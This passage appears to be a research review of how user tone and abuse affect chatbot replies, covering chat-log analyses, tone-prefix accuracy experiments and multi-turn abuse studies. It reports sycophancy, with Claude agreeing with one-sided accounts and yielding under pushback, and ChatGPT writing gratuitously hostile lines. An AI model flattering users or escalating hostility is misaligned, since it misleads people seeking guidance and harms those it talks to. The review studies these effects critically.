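The estimate does not include mistreatment that both detectors missed. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found 4 cases of mistreatment. The estimate also covers more than insults, since about half of the real cases the pattern list flagged were attempts to coerce the model or to obtain sexual content.

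In conversations with at least twelve user messages, the share of messages flagged for profanity, insults or threats rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. Both figures come from the same conversations, so hostile users staying longer cannot explain the rise. Jailbreaks and other forms of pressure were most common in the opening message, which suggests that users had prepared them. However, these figures are based on uncorrected flags, and the judge accepted only 11.5% of the profanity flags. Some of the rise could come from rude language in fiction or role-play.

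The increase suggests that poor answers provoke hostility. The replies just before hostile messages also suggest this. The pattern list flagged users as hostile after 3.16% of replies containing an apology and 1.66% of other replies. Hostility was also more common after refusals. A chatbot often apologises because something has gone wrong, and more than half of the genuine apologies in a small sample merely deflected the complaint. But some of these users were already hostile. When Zeng and colleagues adjusted for the user's previous message, the odds ratio for apologies fell from 1.56 to 1.25.

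Comparing models gives the opposite impression, because those that apologised more received less hostility. The share of conversations containing harassment varied 13-fold between models, but the gap was largest in users' first messages, before the model had replied, so some models evidently attracted more hostile users. Zeng and colleagues make no causal claim about apologies.

### A worked example of confounding

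If poor answers make users swear, swearing and poor answers will occur together in chat logs even if swearing has no effect on the model. This is a problem for a much-reported study by Searchable, a vendor that Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* describes as an AI visibility platform. Searchable analysed more than 8 million messages that opted-in American users sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026.

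TechRadar's *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?* reported that chatbots resolved 35% of complaints in the next reply when the user complained without swearing or insults, but 24% when the user swore at or insulted them. TechRadar's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* reported that by the end of the conversation, chatbots had fixed 41% of the civil complaints and 31% of the others. Both articles advise people to be civil.

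Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both of the things being compared. Here the third factor could be the difficulty of the problem. Suppose chatbots fix 45% of easy problems and 15% of hard ones, whatever the user's tone. Suppose also that 67% of calm complaints concern easy problems, compared with 30% of sworn ones. The overall rates are then:

$$\text{calm: } 0.67 \times 45\% + 0.33 \times 15\% \approx 35\%$$

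$$\text{sworn: } 0.30 \times 45\% + 0.70 \times 15\% = 24\%$$

This example reproduces Searchable's entire gap without any tone effect. Its percentages for easy and hard problems are invented, so it does not show that difficulty caused the real gap, but difficulty is a plausible cause. In Searchable's data, the most common triggers for abuse were chatbots failing to follow instructions (19%), giving wrong answers (18%) and misunderstanding requests (15%). A user whose third attempt has just failed is more likely to swear than one whose first attempt has, and the model has already failed to solve that user's problem three times.

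Angry complaints may also contain less detail, just as polite requests often contain more. Researchers could compare calm and angry complaints about equally difficult problems, but they would need a good measure of difficulty. Randomised tests of tone don't need one, because the model gets the same task in different wording.

### Sycophancy in a million Claude conversations

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, rather than conversations from people who had reported harm. Anthropic filtered the sample for unique users, which left about 639,000 conversations, and then selected the roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, for example about a job or a partner.

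An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations. The rate was highest for spirituality (38%), followed by relationships (25%), but relationship conversations were common enough to include the most sycophantic cases. In some of these, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and in others it helped users read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness.

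The 9% is not comparable with the figure of more than 70% for the 19 harmed users, because Anthropic counted conversations rather than messages, used a different definition of sycophancy and studied a different chatbot. Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, did the grading, although Anthropic staff checked a small subset by hand.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, for example by criticising its first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and in 9% of those where they didn't. This finding bears most directly on users' influence, but topic could be a confounder, since users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas.

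Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, and the rate of sycophancy in the rest works out at about 7%. Relationship conversations were a larger share of those with pushback, so even if pushback had no effect, the rate of sycophancy would be about 9.7% with pushback and 8.9% without. That explains less than one percentage point of the nine-point gap, although finer differences in topic could explain more.

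Another part of the gap may come from how sycophancy is defined. One of the four criteria is whether Claude keeps its position when challenged, which it can fail only if the user challenges it. But giving way under pressure is still a real change in what Claude tells the user, and Anthropic believes that pushback helps cause it.

Anthropic used these patterns to create training material for later models and then ran a stress test. It took real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, had newer models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own, and graded the next reply. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The users' messages were fixed, so differences in user behaviour cannot explain this drop. But Opus 4.7 differed from Opus 4.6 in many ways, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training material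 caused the improvement.

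## Experiments that change only the tone of a prompt

In chat logs, angry users may have harder problems. Experimenters can rule this out by writing the messages themselves. They usually take a set of questions with known answers, put a polite or rude sentence in front of each one, and send every version to the model in a new conversation. They then compare the share of correct answers for each tone. Because the answer key is fixed, the experimenters' expectations cannot affect the scoring.

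The method covers only a small part of what users report. It tests one text message at a time, usually a multiple-choice question. It cannot show whether warmth makes a model more reflective or affectionate. Adding a rude sentence also adds words, and often a demand, so it is hard to change only the tone.

### Eight levels of politeness

In *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), Yin, Wang and colleagues started from the idea that models mirror human communication, in which politeness often brings more cooperation. They wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness and tested models in English, Chinese and Japanese. They concluded that impolite prompts often led to poor performance, but very polite ones did not guarantee better results.

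*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) summarises some of the scores on multiple-choice questions. The rudest of the eight prompts, which called the model a scumbag, lowered the accuracy of two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. With the other seven prompts, GPT-3.5 scored between 57.1% and 60.0%, and its accuracy did not rise steadily with politeness. GPT-4 scored 76.5% with the rudest prompt and 75.8% with the politest.

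GPT-4 scored lowest (73.9%) at politeness level 3 and highest (79.1%) at level 4. If politeness itself drove accuracy, neighbouring levels should give similar scores, so the five-point gap suggests that the particular words mattered more.

### A test in which rudeness did better

Dobariya and Kumar, of Pennsylvania State University, tested GPT-4o and found the opposite of what Yin and colleagues had reported. They used 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, each in five tones. A very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The neutral version had no added sentence. ChatGPT's Deep Research feature wrote both the questions and the answer key, so if the key contained mistakes, correct answers would be marked wrong.

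Dobariya and Kumar ran the whole test ten times in each tone. Average accuracy rose with each step in rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts through 81.4%, 82.2% and 82.8% to 84.8% for very rude ones. They compared the tones using paired t-tests, which give a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if tone had no effect. Eight of the ten pairs of tones had p-values below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

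The gap of four percentage points between very polite and very rude prompts amounts to two questions on a 50-question test. GPT-4o got 40 or 41 questions right in every very polite run and between 41 and 43 in every very rude one. The runs agree so closely because they repeat the same questions with the same kinds of prefix. Ten runs are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, just as measuring 50 people ten times does not provide data on 500 people. They show that the gap would probably recur if someone soon repeated the test on these 50 questions, but finding out whether rudeness helps with other questions would require testing more questions.

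A sign test treats each question as one piece of evidence. It ignores questions that the model gets right in both tones or wrong in both, and counts only those that flip. Suppose that four questions are right only with the rude prompt and two are right only with the polite one, which gives the net difference of two. If tone had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as four to two, in either direction, is:

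$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{6}{4} + \binom{6}{5} + \binom{6}{6}}{2^6} = 2 \times \frac{15 + 6 + 1}{64} \approx 0.69$$

A difference this large would therefore be unsurprising even if tone had no effect. The split of four to two is invented, but no split with a net difference of two comes close to statistical significance. Three to one gives a p of about 0.63, and two to none gives 0.5. Even if every change went the same way, at least six questions would have to flip for p to fall below 0.05.

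None of this shows that tone has no effect on GPT-4o. Fifty questions are too few to tell a real four-point effect from chance.

The same researchers repeated the test in February 2026 and reported the results in a second paper, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026). This time GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones, so the gap had shrunk from 4 points to 0.4. In 2025 neutral prompts had scored 1.4 points higher than very polite ones (p = 0.002), but in 2026 they scored 1.8 points lower (p = 0.02). Both differences were statistically significant, although they point in opposite directions on the same 50 questions. OpenAI may have changed the model in between, or some detail of the test may have differed, but in either case the small p-values in the first test did not mean that the result would last.

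### Larger tests

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested very polite and very rude prefixes from the Penn State study on 1,446 exam-style questions in six subjects, using GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They ran each question ten times and averaged the runs into one score per question before comparing questions, so the repeated runs did not count as extra evidence.

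Testing three models on six subjects with three pairs of tones gave 54 comparisons. Only four showed statistically significant differences, all in philosophy or law. In philosophy, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout each scored about 3 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones. GPT-4o mini also scored about 2 points lower when the prompts were very polite. In law, Llama 4 Scout scored about 2 points lower when the prompts were very rude. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effects.

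At a threshold of 5%, chance alone would produce 2.7 significant results in 54 comparisons on average. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of getting four or more by chance would be:

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{54}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{54-k} \approx 0.28$$

The comparisons overlap, so 0.28 is only a rough guide, but four significant results are weak evidence. The direction of the differences is more suggestive, since very rude prompts did worse in 27 of the 36 comparisons that included them and better in only 5. These comparisons overlap too, because they share questions and prompts, but they don't support the idea that rudeness helps.

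Dobariya and Kumar's second paper also includes a larger test of four models on 570 questions from 57 subjects. It added two extreme tones, with one prefix that flattered the model by saying it was never wrong and another that threatened to destroy it. GPT-4o's accuracy varied by only 2.1 points across the seven tones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.3. The other two models varied much more. GPT-5-nano fell from 82.4% with no prefix to 71.2% with threats, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 73.0% with polite prompts and 60.5% with flattering ones.

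Flash Lite gave effectively the same answers in all ten runs, so Dobariya and Kumar compared individual questions instead of runs. The model got 59 fewer of the 570 questions right with the flattering prefix than with no prefix, which is far too large a difference to put down to chance. A single irrelevant sentence can therefore substantially reduce some models' accuracy.

Much of this sensitivity disappeared in a follow-up study of the same four models, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026). The same two researchers again used 570 questions and seven tones, but they wrote new prefixes of similar length and told the models to reason step by step before answering. The spread between the best and worst tone fell from 11.1 points to 0.8 for GPT-5-nano, and from 12.5 to 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

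The ranking of the tones also changed. Threats had been the worst tone for GPT-5-nano and were now the second best. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the neutral tone went from worst to best. Kumar and Dobariya changed the prefixes and the instruction to reason at the same time, so their results cannot show which change mattered. The instruction is a plausible cause, because reasoning first gives a model a chance to recover from a distracting opening before it answers. A model that must reply with a single letter gives its answer in its first token.

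The remaining three-point gap for Flash Lite, between the neutral and rude prefixes, amounts to 17 questions. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that the model got wrong only with the rude prefix, so it must have got 8 wrong only with the neutral one. A sign test on 25 against 8 gives a p-value of about 0.005. But this was the largest of 21 differences between pairs of tones for this model, and the largest of many differences often looks significant by chance. A simple, strict correction is to multiply the p-value by 21, which gives about 0.10.

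In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) had people write their own praise, blame or anger to GPT-4o and had raters judge how much its answers improved. The table compares this test with the accuracy tests.

| Study | Models | Size | Effect of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobariya and Kumar, October 2025 | GPT-4o | 50 questions, 5 tones | Very rude 4.0 points above very polite |
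| Cai and colleagues, December 2025 | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout | 1,446 questions, 3 tones | 4 of 54 comparisons significant; largest difference 3.2 points |
| Bernays and colleagues, January 2026 | GPT-4o | 131 people, 4 conditions | On a 5-point scale of improvement, praise 0.86 and anger 0.69 above neutral; blame not significant |
| Dobariya and Kumar, May 2026 (repeat) | GPT-4o | The same 50 questions, 5 tones | Very rude 0.4 points above very polite |
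| Dobariya and Kumar, May 2026 (larger test) | GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 570 questions, 7 tones | Best and worst tones 2.1, 11.1, 1.3 and 12.5 points apart |
| Kumar and Dobariya, July 2026 | The same four models | 570 questions, 7 tones | Best and worst tones 1.2, 0.8, 2.5 and 3.0 points apart |

Most of the differences in accuracy are smaller than the 11-point gap between civil and abusive complaints in Searchable's chat logs. The experiments and the logs measure different outcomes, but the contrast fits the suspicion that much of Searchable's gap came from the problems people were complaining about.

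### Emotional sentences

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the user's stated emotion instead of politeness. They placed a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. They tested three models with the temperature set to 0, which removes most of the randomness from the replies. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. Accuracy was especially stable on arithmetic and medical questions and varied more on questions about social situations, perhaps because emotion is relevant to them.

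The researchers also checked whether their sentences were too mild or too artificial to have an effect. On medical questions, changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made only a modest further difference. Four graduate students then wrote emotional sentences for 250 medical questions, and the researchers could score 219 of them. The results followed the same pattern as with model-written sentences.

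Zhao and colleagues then trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question, using records of which emotions had led to correct answers on other questions. This gave more reliable gains than using the same emotion for every question, which suggests that a prefix can change which questions a model gets right even when it hardly changes the total number of correct answers. But a network that chose among six unemotional sentences might do just as well, in which case the emotion would not be the cause of the gains.

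Other results are similarly small or inconsistent. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports that each of four emotions changed factual accuracy by less than 2%. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and that it was hard to predict which. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects also depended on the language and on the earlier turns of the dialogue.

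### Praise, blame and anger in people's own words

Bernays and colleagues ran an experiment closer to ordinary use. Their participants asked GPT-4o to write a public statement for a company whose toy had caused health complaints, and then asked it twice to improve the statement. The researchers randomly assigned each person to praise the model, blame it, express anger or stay neutral, and gave them a definition and an example of the assigned emotion.

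Four raters scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The average was 3.70 after praise, 3.53 after anger, 3.32 after blame and 2.84 after neutral requests. Praise and anger both scored significantly higher than the neutral tone, so kindness cannot be the whole explanation. The replies did not differ significantly in length, and the overall difference between tones remained after the researchers adjusted for prompt length.

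Because participants chose their own words, the groups may have differed in what they asked for as well as in tone. An angry person may point out that the statement contains no apology, while someone trying to stay neutral may just ask for a better version. The complaint would be more useful to a model even without the anger. The researchers could test this by removing only the emotional words from each message and sending the edited messages to the model.

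The raters did not know which group each participant belonged to. However, they also checked whether participants had expressed the assigned emotion, and the messages they read to do this would usually reveal the group. Raters who read an enthusiastic exchange may have judged the final statement more generously. The researchers also excluded 64 of the 200 participants because those participants had not asked for the right kind of statement. Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable.

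A second task, about whether the company should warn its customers and risk collapse, gave results that are hard to use. According to the abstract, anger made GPT-4o put less weight on corporate interests and blame made it put more weight on the public interest. In the results section, however, anger reduced the weight on the public interest and blame reduced the weight on corporate interests. Neither overall test reached significance (p = 0.053 and 0.056). One reported average is 1.08 with a standard deviation of 0.99, a combination that is impossible on the 1-to-5 scale the paper describes.

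### The length and cost of replies

Tone can change how much a model writes even when accuracy stays about the same. In Kumar and Dobariya's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 1,222 tokens after the neutral prefix and 2,195 after the polite one, an increase of 80%. Its accuracy was 88.2% with the neutral prefix and 87.7% with the polite one. GPT-4o's output varied less, from 223 tokens after the rude prefix to 291 after the flattering one. Companies that build products on these models usually pay per output token, so longer replies cost them more.

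Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, found a small effect in the opposite direction. They took real requests to ChatGPT and had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each one in the opposite tone, for example turning "Write a critique" into "Could you please write a critique". They kept 15,961 pairs in which the two versions differed by no more than five tokens, and sent both versions to GPT-4 Turbo. After adjusting for prompt length, they found that replies to polite requests were about 14 tokens shorter, or 3% of an average reply.

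With so many pairs, the 14-token difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But politeness and prompt length together account for less than 1% of the variation between replies. The rewriting may also have introduced a bias. Only about 21% of the original requests were polite, so the model wrote most of the polite versions and people wrote most of the others. Alavi and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes corrected grammar as it changed the tone. They removed pairs with larger differences, but smaller corrections may have remained. If requests with better grammar get shorter replies, these corrections may account for part of the 14-token difference. Having the model also rewrite each request without changing its tone would test this.

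The researchers then asked 401 people to rate the quality of a reply on a 7-point scale. The average was 5.26 for replies to polite requests and 5.37 for the others, not a significant difference. The ratings covered only 20 requests in each tone and left out technical topics, so there could still be a small difference in quality. A reader would probably not notice 14 missing tokens in a reply of nearly 500.

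Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, found much larger differences. They sorted 30 real conversations with a cooking assistant into four styles, from very polite to very terse, and added an impolite style of their own. They then had one language model play users in each style and another play the assistant, producing 18,000 conversations across six recipes and three small models. Another model counted the separate pieces of useful information in the replies.

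Users whose style the researchers call "engagement-seeking" received 63% to 89% more words than terse users, depending on the model, but only 21% to 38% more information. Impolite users received 16% to 32% more words than polite and engaged users, but roughly the same amount of information. As a result, the polite and engaged users got 26% to 49% more information per unit of energy.

These styles differ in much more than politeness. Engagement-seeking users ask many varied questions, such as whether they need to remove the zest, while terse users often just write "next". The researchers measured words and information per recipe step, and a simulated user could ask up to two questions about each step, so one who asked more would receive more text. The impolite users also criticised the answers and called them irrelevant, which gives the assistant a reason to explain itself. The study is good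 evidence that how a user converses affects how much the assistant tells them, but it does not isolate the effect of politeness.

### Attitude, or something that comes with it

Rude messages are often more direct, and a request for a short answer can shorten a reply even when it isn't hostile. Kumar and Dobariya's rude prefix begins "Do not waste my time or give any extra text." They ask for an answer without commentary in the very rude prefix and demand an instant answer in the threatening one. The neutral prefix, though not hostile, also contains a request for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option". The flattering, very polite and polite prefixes contain no request for a short answer, and the polite one includes an instruction to evaluate the question carefully.

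Reply lengths closely follow this division. GPT-4o wrote 277 to 291 tokens after the three prefixes that did not request brevity or speed, and 223 to 270 after the four that did. The two ranges do not overlap for GPT-5-nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite either. Gemini 2.5 Flash has one exception, the threatening prefix, which drew its longest replies. Since the neutral prefix belongs to the same group as the hostile ones, directness explains the pattern better than hostility does. It would also explain why Alavi and colleagues, whose polite and non-polite requests asked for the same thing, found such a small effect.

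Prompt length is another possible cause. In the October 2025 test the neutral version had no prefix, so differences between it and the other versions could come from the tone of the added sentence or simply from adding one. Kumar and Dobariya largely solved this problem by keeping every prefix between 18 and 25 words.

Unusual wording may matter too. Dobariya and Kumar suggested in 2025 that perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, might play a part. Earlier research had linked lower perplexity to better performance, and one of their very rude prefixes, "Hey gofer, figure this out", is an unusual way to introduce an exam question. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) reports that trivial "positive thinking" additions to a system prompt can dramatically change scores on reasoning questions. Dobariya and Kumar also cite research in which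 minor changes in formatting and wording moved accuracy by up to 76 points on some tasks. Models this sensitive to wording will score somewhat differently on polite and rude prompts even if they don't respond to the tone itself.

In their 2026 paper on accuracy, Dobariya and Kumar offer a proposal they call speculative, that tone affects how much reasoning a model does. A threat might make Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more carefully, while GPT-5-nano might use its effort to check whether the message is safe. Their main evidence is that response times for Flash Lite varied by up to 40% between tones, but longer replies would also take more time.

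Better control prompts could separate these explanations. To test directness, researchers could write polite and rude versions of two requests, one for a brief answer and one for a full explanation. If both versions of the brief request drew about 220 tokens and both versions of the detailed one drew about 290, the request would account for the whole difference. To test prompt length, they could add a neutral sentence with the same number of tokens. To test unusual wording, they could add an unemotional sentence that is equally unlikely under the model, such as a remark about the colour of a boat.

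Experiments also need to test many phrasings of each tone. If ten polite prefixes gave scores ranging from 80% to 84%, and ten rude ones covered the same range, a researcher who picked one of each could find a four-point advantage for either tone. Testing many prefixes would show whether scores differ more between tones than between phrasings of the same tone.

Many users are interested in the explanation that the model responds to how they treat it. A suitable control would aim the same hostile words at someone else, for example by putting either "you are an idiot" or "my landlord is an idiot" before the same question. If both sentences had the same effect, that effect would not depend on the insult being aimed at the model.

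## Experiments in which the user stays hostile or friendly over many turns

A single polite or rude sentence has small and inconsistent effects on accuracy. But users who believe their attitude matters are usually thinking of a whole conversation in which they have been kind or cruel, all of which stays in the model's context.

The effect of a hostile history is hard to isolate because the user's messages often get ruder as the conversation goes on. If a model's tenth reply is colder than its first, the model may be responding to the whole history or only to the latest message, which is often the rudest. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to keep the last message the same and change only what came before it.

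### Arguments over parking spaces

In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) used five real arguments about parking from YouTube videos. They gave ChatGPT each argument one turn at a time, together with everything said so far. At each turn they asked for "the most plausible response" by one speaker to another, then compared ChatGPT's line with what the person actually said.

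The paper identifies the system as "ChatGPT 4.0 (1.2025.203)". The number in brackets looks like the version number of the ChatGPT app rather than of a model, so it does not show which model wrote the replies.

The researchers gave every turn an impoliteness score:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{impolite formulas} + \text{impolite words} + \text{personal address} + \text{scaled length}$$

An impolite formula is a stock pattern such as an insult or a threat. Aiming the remark at "you" adds one point, and longer turns score higher. "You idiot" therefore scores 4 before the adjustment for length.

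ChatGPT's score rose by 0.08 points per turn on average, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.01 to 0.14. Over 15 turns, that adds about 1.2 points, roughly the value of one more insulting word. Some lines were much worse than this average suggests. In one dispute, ChatGPT had a speaker threaten to scratch the other person's car with a key.

People were still ruder overall, by about half a point per turn, but ChatGPT was sometimes ruder than they were. In one argument, a woman joined in by saying "Excuse me" and asking someone to move. ChatGPT's version of her first line began "Jesus, get a grip". Sarcasm or other implied insults appeared in 27% of ChatGPT's lines, compared with 9% of the human ones. The score leaves out implied insults, so it may understate how hostile ChatGPT's lines were.

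In Tantucci and Culpeper's study, ChatGPT wrote lines for a person in a quarrel, where a polite line would often have been a poor prediction. Nobody was rude to ChatGPT itself, so the experiment doesn't support the claim in Lancaster University's press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". Tantucci and Culpeper say they did not ask ChatGPT to reproduce the human conversations, but their prompt asked it to play one of the people arguing. ChatGPT's explanations of its choices fit this role. In one, it discussed what "C" could do next, as if describing a character.

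The rise over time is also hard to interpret, because real arguments tend to escalate and the later human turns were probably ruder than the early ones. A model that matched only the rudeness of the latest turn would show the same rise. The researchers' regression includes the turn number but not the rudeness of the turn being answered. They could have tested whether earlier hostility adds to the effect by giving ChatGPT the same late insult with and without the preceding argument.

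ChatGPT sometimes asked for confirmation that the abusive material was for academic research. If the researchers confirmed this in the same chat, their answer stayed in the context and may also have made later replies less restrained. The two researchers scored ChatGPT's lines themselves, so they knew that a machine had written them. A check on a fifth of the data showed good agreement between coders, but they could have agreed because they shared the same expectation.

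Microsoft believed that Bing sometimes reflected its users' tone. Testing that would require insulting a chatbot that is speaking as itself.

### Five turns of increasing abuse

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, insulted the models directly. Their scripted user begins with a harmless request for help with coding, facts, planning or writing. The next four messages escalate from frustration to an insult, then to personal abuse and then to sustained abuse, while the task stays the same. They wrote eight scripts, each in English and Chinese, and ran each version three times, which gave 48 escalating conversations per model. They tested eight models in July 2026 and added no system prompt of their own.

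Each model also had eight conversations in which the user stayed frustrated but never became insulting. Altogether the study contains 448 conversations of five turns each, or 2,240 replies.

A model can stop helping without refusing, so the study separates hard disengagement from soft withdrawal. In hard disengagement, the model says unconditionally that it will not continue and offers no way to resume. In soft withdrawal, it pulls back without completely ending the conversation. "I will leave the conversation here" counts as hard disengagement, but an offer to continue if the insults stop does not.

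The study also records whether a reply offers further help and whether it contains any work on a task, such as code or an explanation. A reply like "I can help when you are ready" offers help but contains no work on a task. The last measure is boundary setting, which means that the model comments on how the user is treating it.

Three language models judged each reply by majority vote. They saw one user message and the reply to it, but not the name of the model that wrote it. The judges could see the abuse, but this should not favour any tested model because all of them received the same scripts. Human coders agreed with the judges fairly well on hard disengagement, with an F1 score of 0.84 (F1 combines false alarms and missed cases, and its maximum is 1). The score for soft withdrawal was only 0.64 to 0.68, so the soft withdrawal results are less reliable.

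The table gives the percentage of each model's 48 replies to the final, most abusive message.

| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Offers further help | Does task-related work | Sets a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65 | 100 | 17 | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 88 | 100 | 15 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 6 | 83 | 79 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 23 | 44 | 25 | 23 |
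| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 25 | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 29 | 100 | 92 | 75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 | 25 | 52 | 23 | 15 |
| Qwen3 Max | 27 | 35 | 50 | 33 | 38 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ended half of its conversations, usually with a short closing line and never with a comment on the user's tone. Claude Fable 5 ended none and always offered more help, but it did task-related work in only 7 of 48 replies, while Grok 4.5 kept working in 44 of 48. Counting only refusals would show no effect of abuse on Claude.

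Guey and colleagues tested whether the models really differ in hard disengagement by shuffling the model names within each set of matched conversations 100,000 times. If the names made no difference, some shuffles should have produced gaps as large as the real ones. None did, which gives:

$$p = \frac{0 + 1}{100{,}000 + 1} \approx 0.00001$$

The researchers add one to the top and bottom of the fraction because a limited number of shuffles cannot establish a probability of exactly zero. Gemini also remained the most likely to disengage no matter which of the eight scripts they left out. The exact rates are less certain. The 48 conversations are 16 scripts repeated three times, so they are not independent. Even if they were, a count of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

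GPT-5.5 did task-related work in 79% of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model from the same company, did so in 25%. Switching models could by itself change how a chatbot treats a rude user.

No model showed hard disengagement during the first three turns. It happened in 4 of 384 conversations at the fourth turn and 62 at the fifth. The increase could reflect the effect of the earlier turns or the fifth message itself, which is the most abusive. Length alone is an unlikely explanation, because five turns of frustration without insults rarely led to disengagement. On the two scripts available for comparison, models disengaged in 1 of 64 frustrated conversations and 11 of 96 escalating ones. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the history from the severity of the last message. Sending the fifth message at the start of a new conversation would help to do that.

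The figures for task-related work need to be compared with those from a matching polite conversation. By the fifth turn a model may already have answered the request several times and have little to add, even for a pleasant user. Models respond very differently to the same script, but without that comparison nobody can say how much of Claude's low figure is due to abuse.

Models that said the conversation was over did not always say so again at the next turn. The researchers sent the fifth message whatever the model had written. Of the four conversations in which a model had disengaged at the fourth turn, only one contained another hard disengagement at the fifth.

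### The same questions after a polite or rude history

*No Universal Courtesy*, by Mehta and colleagues at Delhi Technological University, comes closest to isolating the effect of the earlier conversation. They put the same 1,500 questions to five models with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after an impolite one, which gave 22,500 replies. The models were Gemini-Pro, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3. The questions, which they published as the PLUM corpus, are in English, Hindi and Spanish and range from friendly to disrespectful.

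Software scored each reply from 0 to 1 on eight qualities, including coherence, grammar, readability and conciseness, and averaged the eight scores. None of them measures whether the answer is correct. The table averages the published scores of the five models. The p-value comes from a test of whether history had any effect in that language.

| Language | No history | Polite history | Impolite history | p-value |
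|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.595 | 0.627 | 0.594 | 0.019 |
| Hindi | 0.506 | 0.531 | 0.527 | 0.392 |
| Spanish | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.545 | 0.247 |

The difference between polite and impolite histories is statistically significant only in English, and a strict correction for testing three languages would raise the p-value to just above 0.05. All five models scored higher after a polite history in English, compared with three in Hindi and two in Spanish. The paper's claim of an advantage of up to 11% comes from one model, Llama 3, in English. GPT-4o mini's scores differed by only 1.5%.

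The effect size for English is an eta-squared of 0.111:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation due to history}}{\text{total variation}} = 0.111$$

This means history accounts for about 11% of the variation in the data the researchers analysed. Each data point was the average of 100 replies, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual replies. History would account for a much smaller share of the variation if replies were analysed individually.

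The English scores were almost the same after an impolite history as with no history, so they do not show that rudeness made replies worse. Polite and impolite histories differed because scores were higher after a polite one, and even that advantage over no history was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Mehta and colleagues nevertheless describe the impolite history as the hazard.

One of the eight measures, context retention, may also favour polite histories. It is the similarity between the model's reply and the user's earlier questions, and a civil, informative reply will probably resemble polite questions more than insulting ones, even if it is equally good in both cases. The paper reports that impolite histories lowered mainly this measure and clarity. It also reports a gap of 0.030 between polite and impolite histories in English. Since context retention is one of eight equally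 weighted measures, it would have to differ by 0.24 to produce the whole gap, but it could easily produce some of it. Scores for conversations with no history are harder to interpret, because there are no earlier questions to compare the reply with.

The researchers began with the impression, from everyday use, that impolite prompts brought less useful replies, which could make users ruder still. They call this a downward spiral. Using software to apply the same formula to every reply helps keep this belief from biasing the results, but the belief could still influence what the researchers choose to measure and how they describe their findings. The results contradicted the initial impression in places, which is some reassurance that the method could produce an unwelcome answer. In Spanish, for example, bluntly challenging questions scored higher than friendly ones.

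A stronger version would use the same earlier questions in both histories, vary only how polite the user is, and have blind raters compare the final answers for accuracy and usefulness. Lengthening the history from one turn to ten or twenty would show whether the effect grows.

### Responses to abuse that the developer intended

A chatbot that stops cooperating with a hostile user may be doing what its developer intended. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) announced that, in the company's consumer chat service, Claude can end a chat if the user persists with abuse or harmful requests after Claude has tried several times to redirect the conversation, or if the user asks it to. Anthropic instructs Claude not to end the chat when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

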